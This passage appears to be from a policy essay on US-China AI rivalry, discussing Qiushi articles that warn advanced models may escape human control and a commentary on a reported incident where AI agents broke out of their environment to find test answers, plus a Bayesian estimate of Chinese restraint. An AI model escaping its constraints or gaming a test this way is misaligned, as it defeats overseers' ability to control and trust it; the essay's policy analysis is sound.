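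On November 16, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, it says, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might threaten human survival. It concludes that no country can deal with such risks alone. Qiushi's website published a shorter version eleven days later, repeating the warning.

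This is the control reading in an official Party journal, with humanity as the thing to protect. The essay also complains that certain unnamed countries treat too much of AI as a security matter, such as by repeatedly imposing export controls. It says this has eroded trust between the great powers and held up cooperation on military AI and on joint risk assessment. So the essay explicitly rejects the security frame, although its complaint also serves China's interest in buying American chips.

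The control reading can also serve national rivalry. On July 24, three days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). The commentary compared the agents to a student who breaks out of an exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. It blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and said the escape proved that this approach could send AI off the rails. A Chinese reader could finish it worried about AI, but also convinced that the problem was American. American coverage of the two airliners in the 1980s similarly treated the other side's disaster as a sign of its character.

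None of these statements shows that China would hold back. A government that planned to race would have good reason to publish the same warnings, in the hope that the leading country would slow down and let it catch up. The November essay doesn't offer to stop anything, either. It calls for giving industry room to experiment, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Still, it deserves more weight than a remark to foreign reporters, because it tells the Party's own readers that advanced AI could threaten everyone, which would be awkward for a government about to start a crash program.

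The essay could matter even if it is only modest evidence that China would hold back. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China would, and judges the essay twice as likely to appear in that case as otherwise. The essay then raises the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46 percent. On the illustrative numbers, that is below the 2/3 threshold for restraint before an accident but above the 1/3 threshold afterward.

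So the claim that China will never hold back is much too confident, though it could turn out to be right. Chinese companies openly pursue AGI, and Miailhe warns that if either country refuses limits, others will have little reason to slow down alone. China's actions would be better evidence than essays. For example, if the joint guardrails that Trump announced required both governments to report escapes from their laboratories, Americans would learn a lot from whether China ever reported one.
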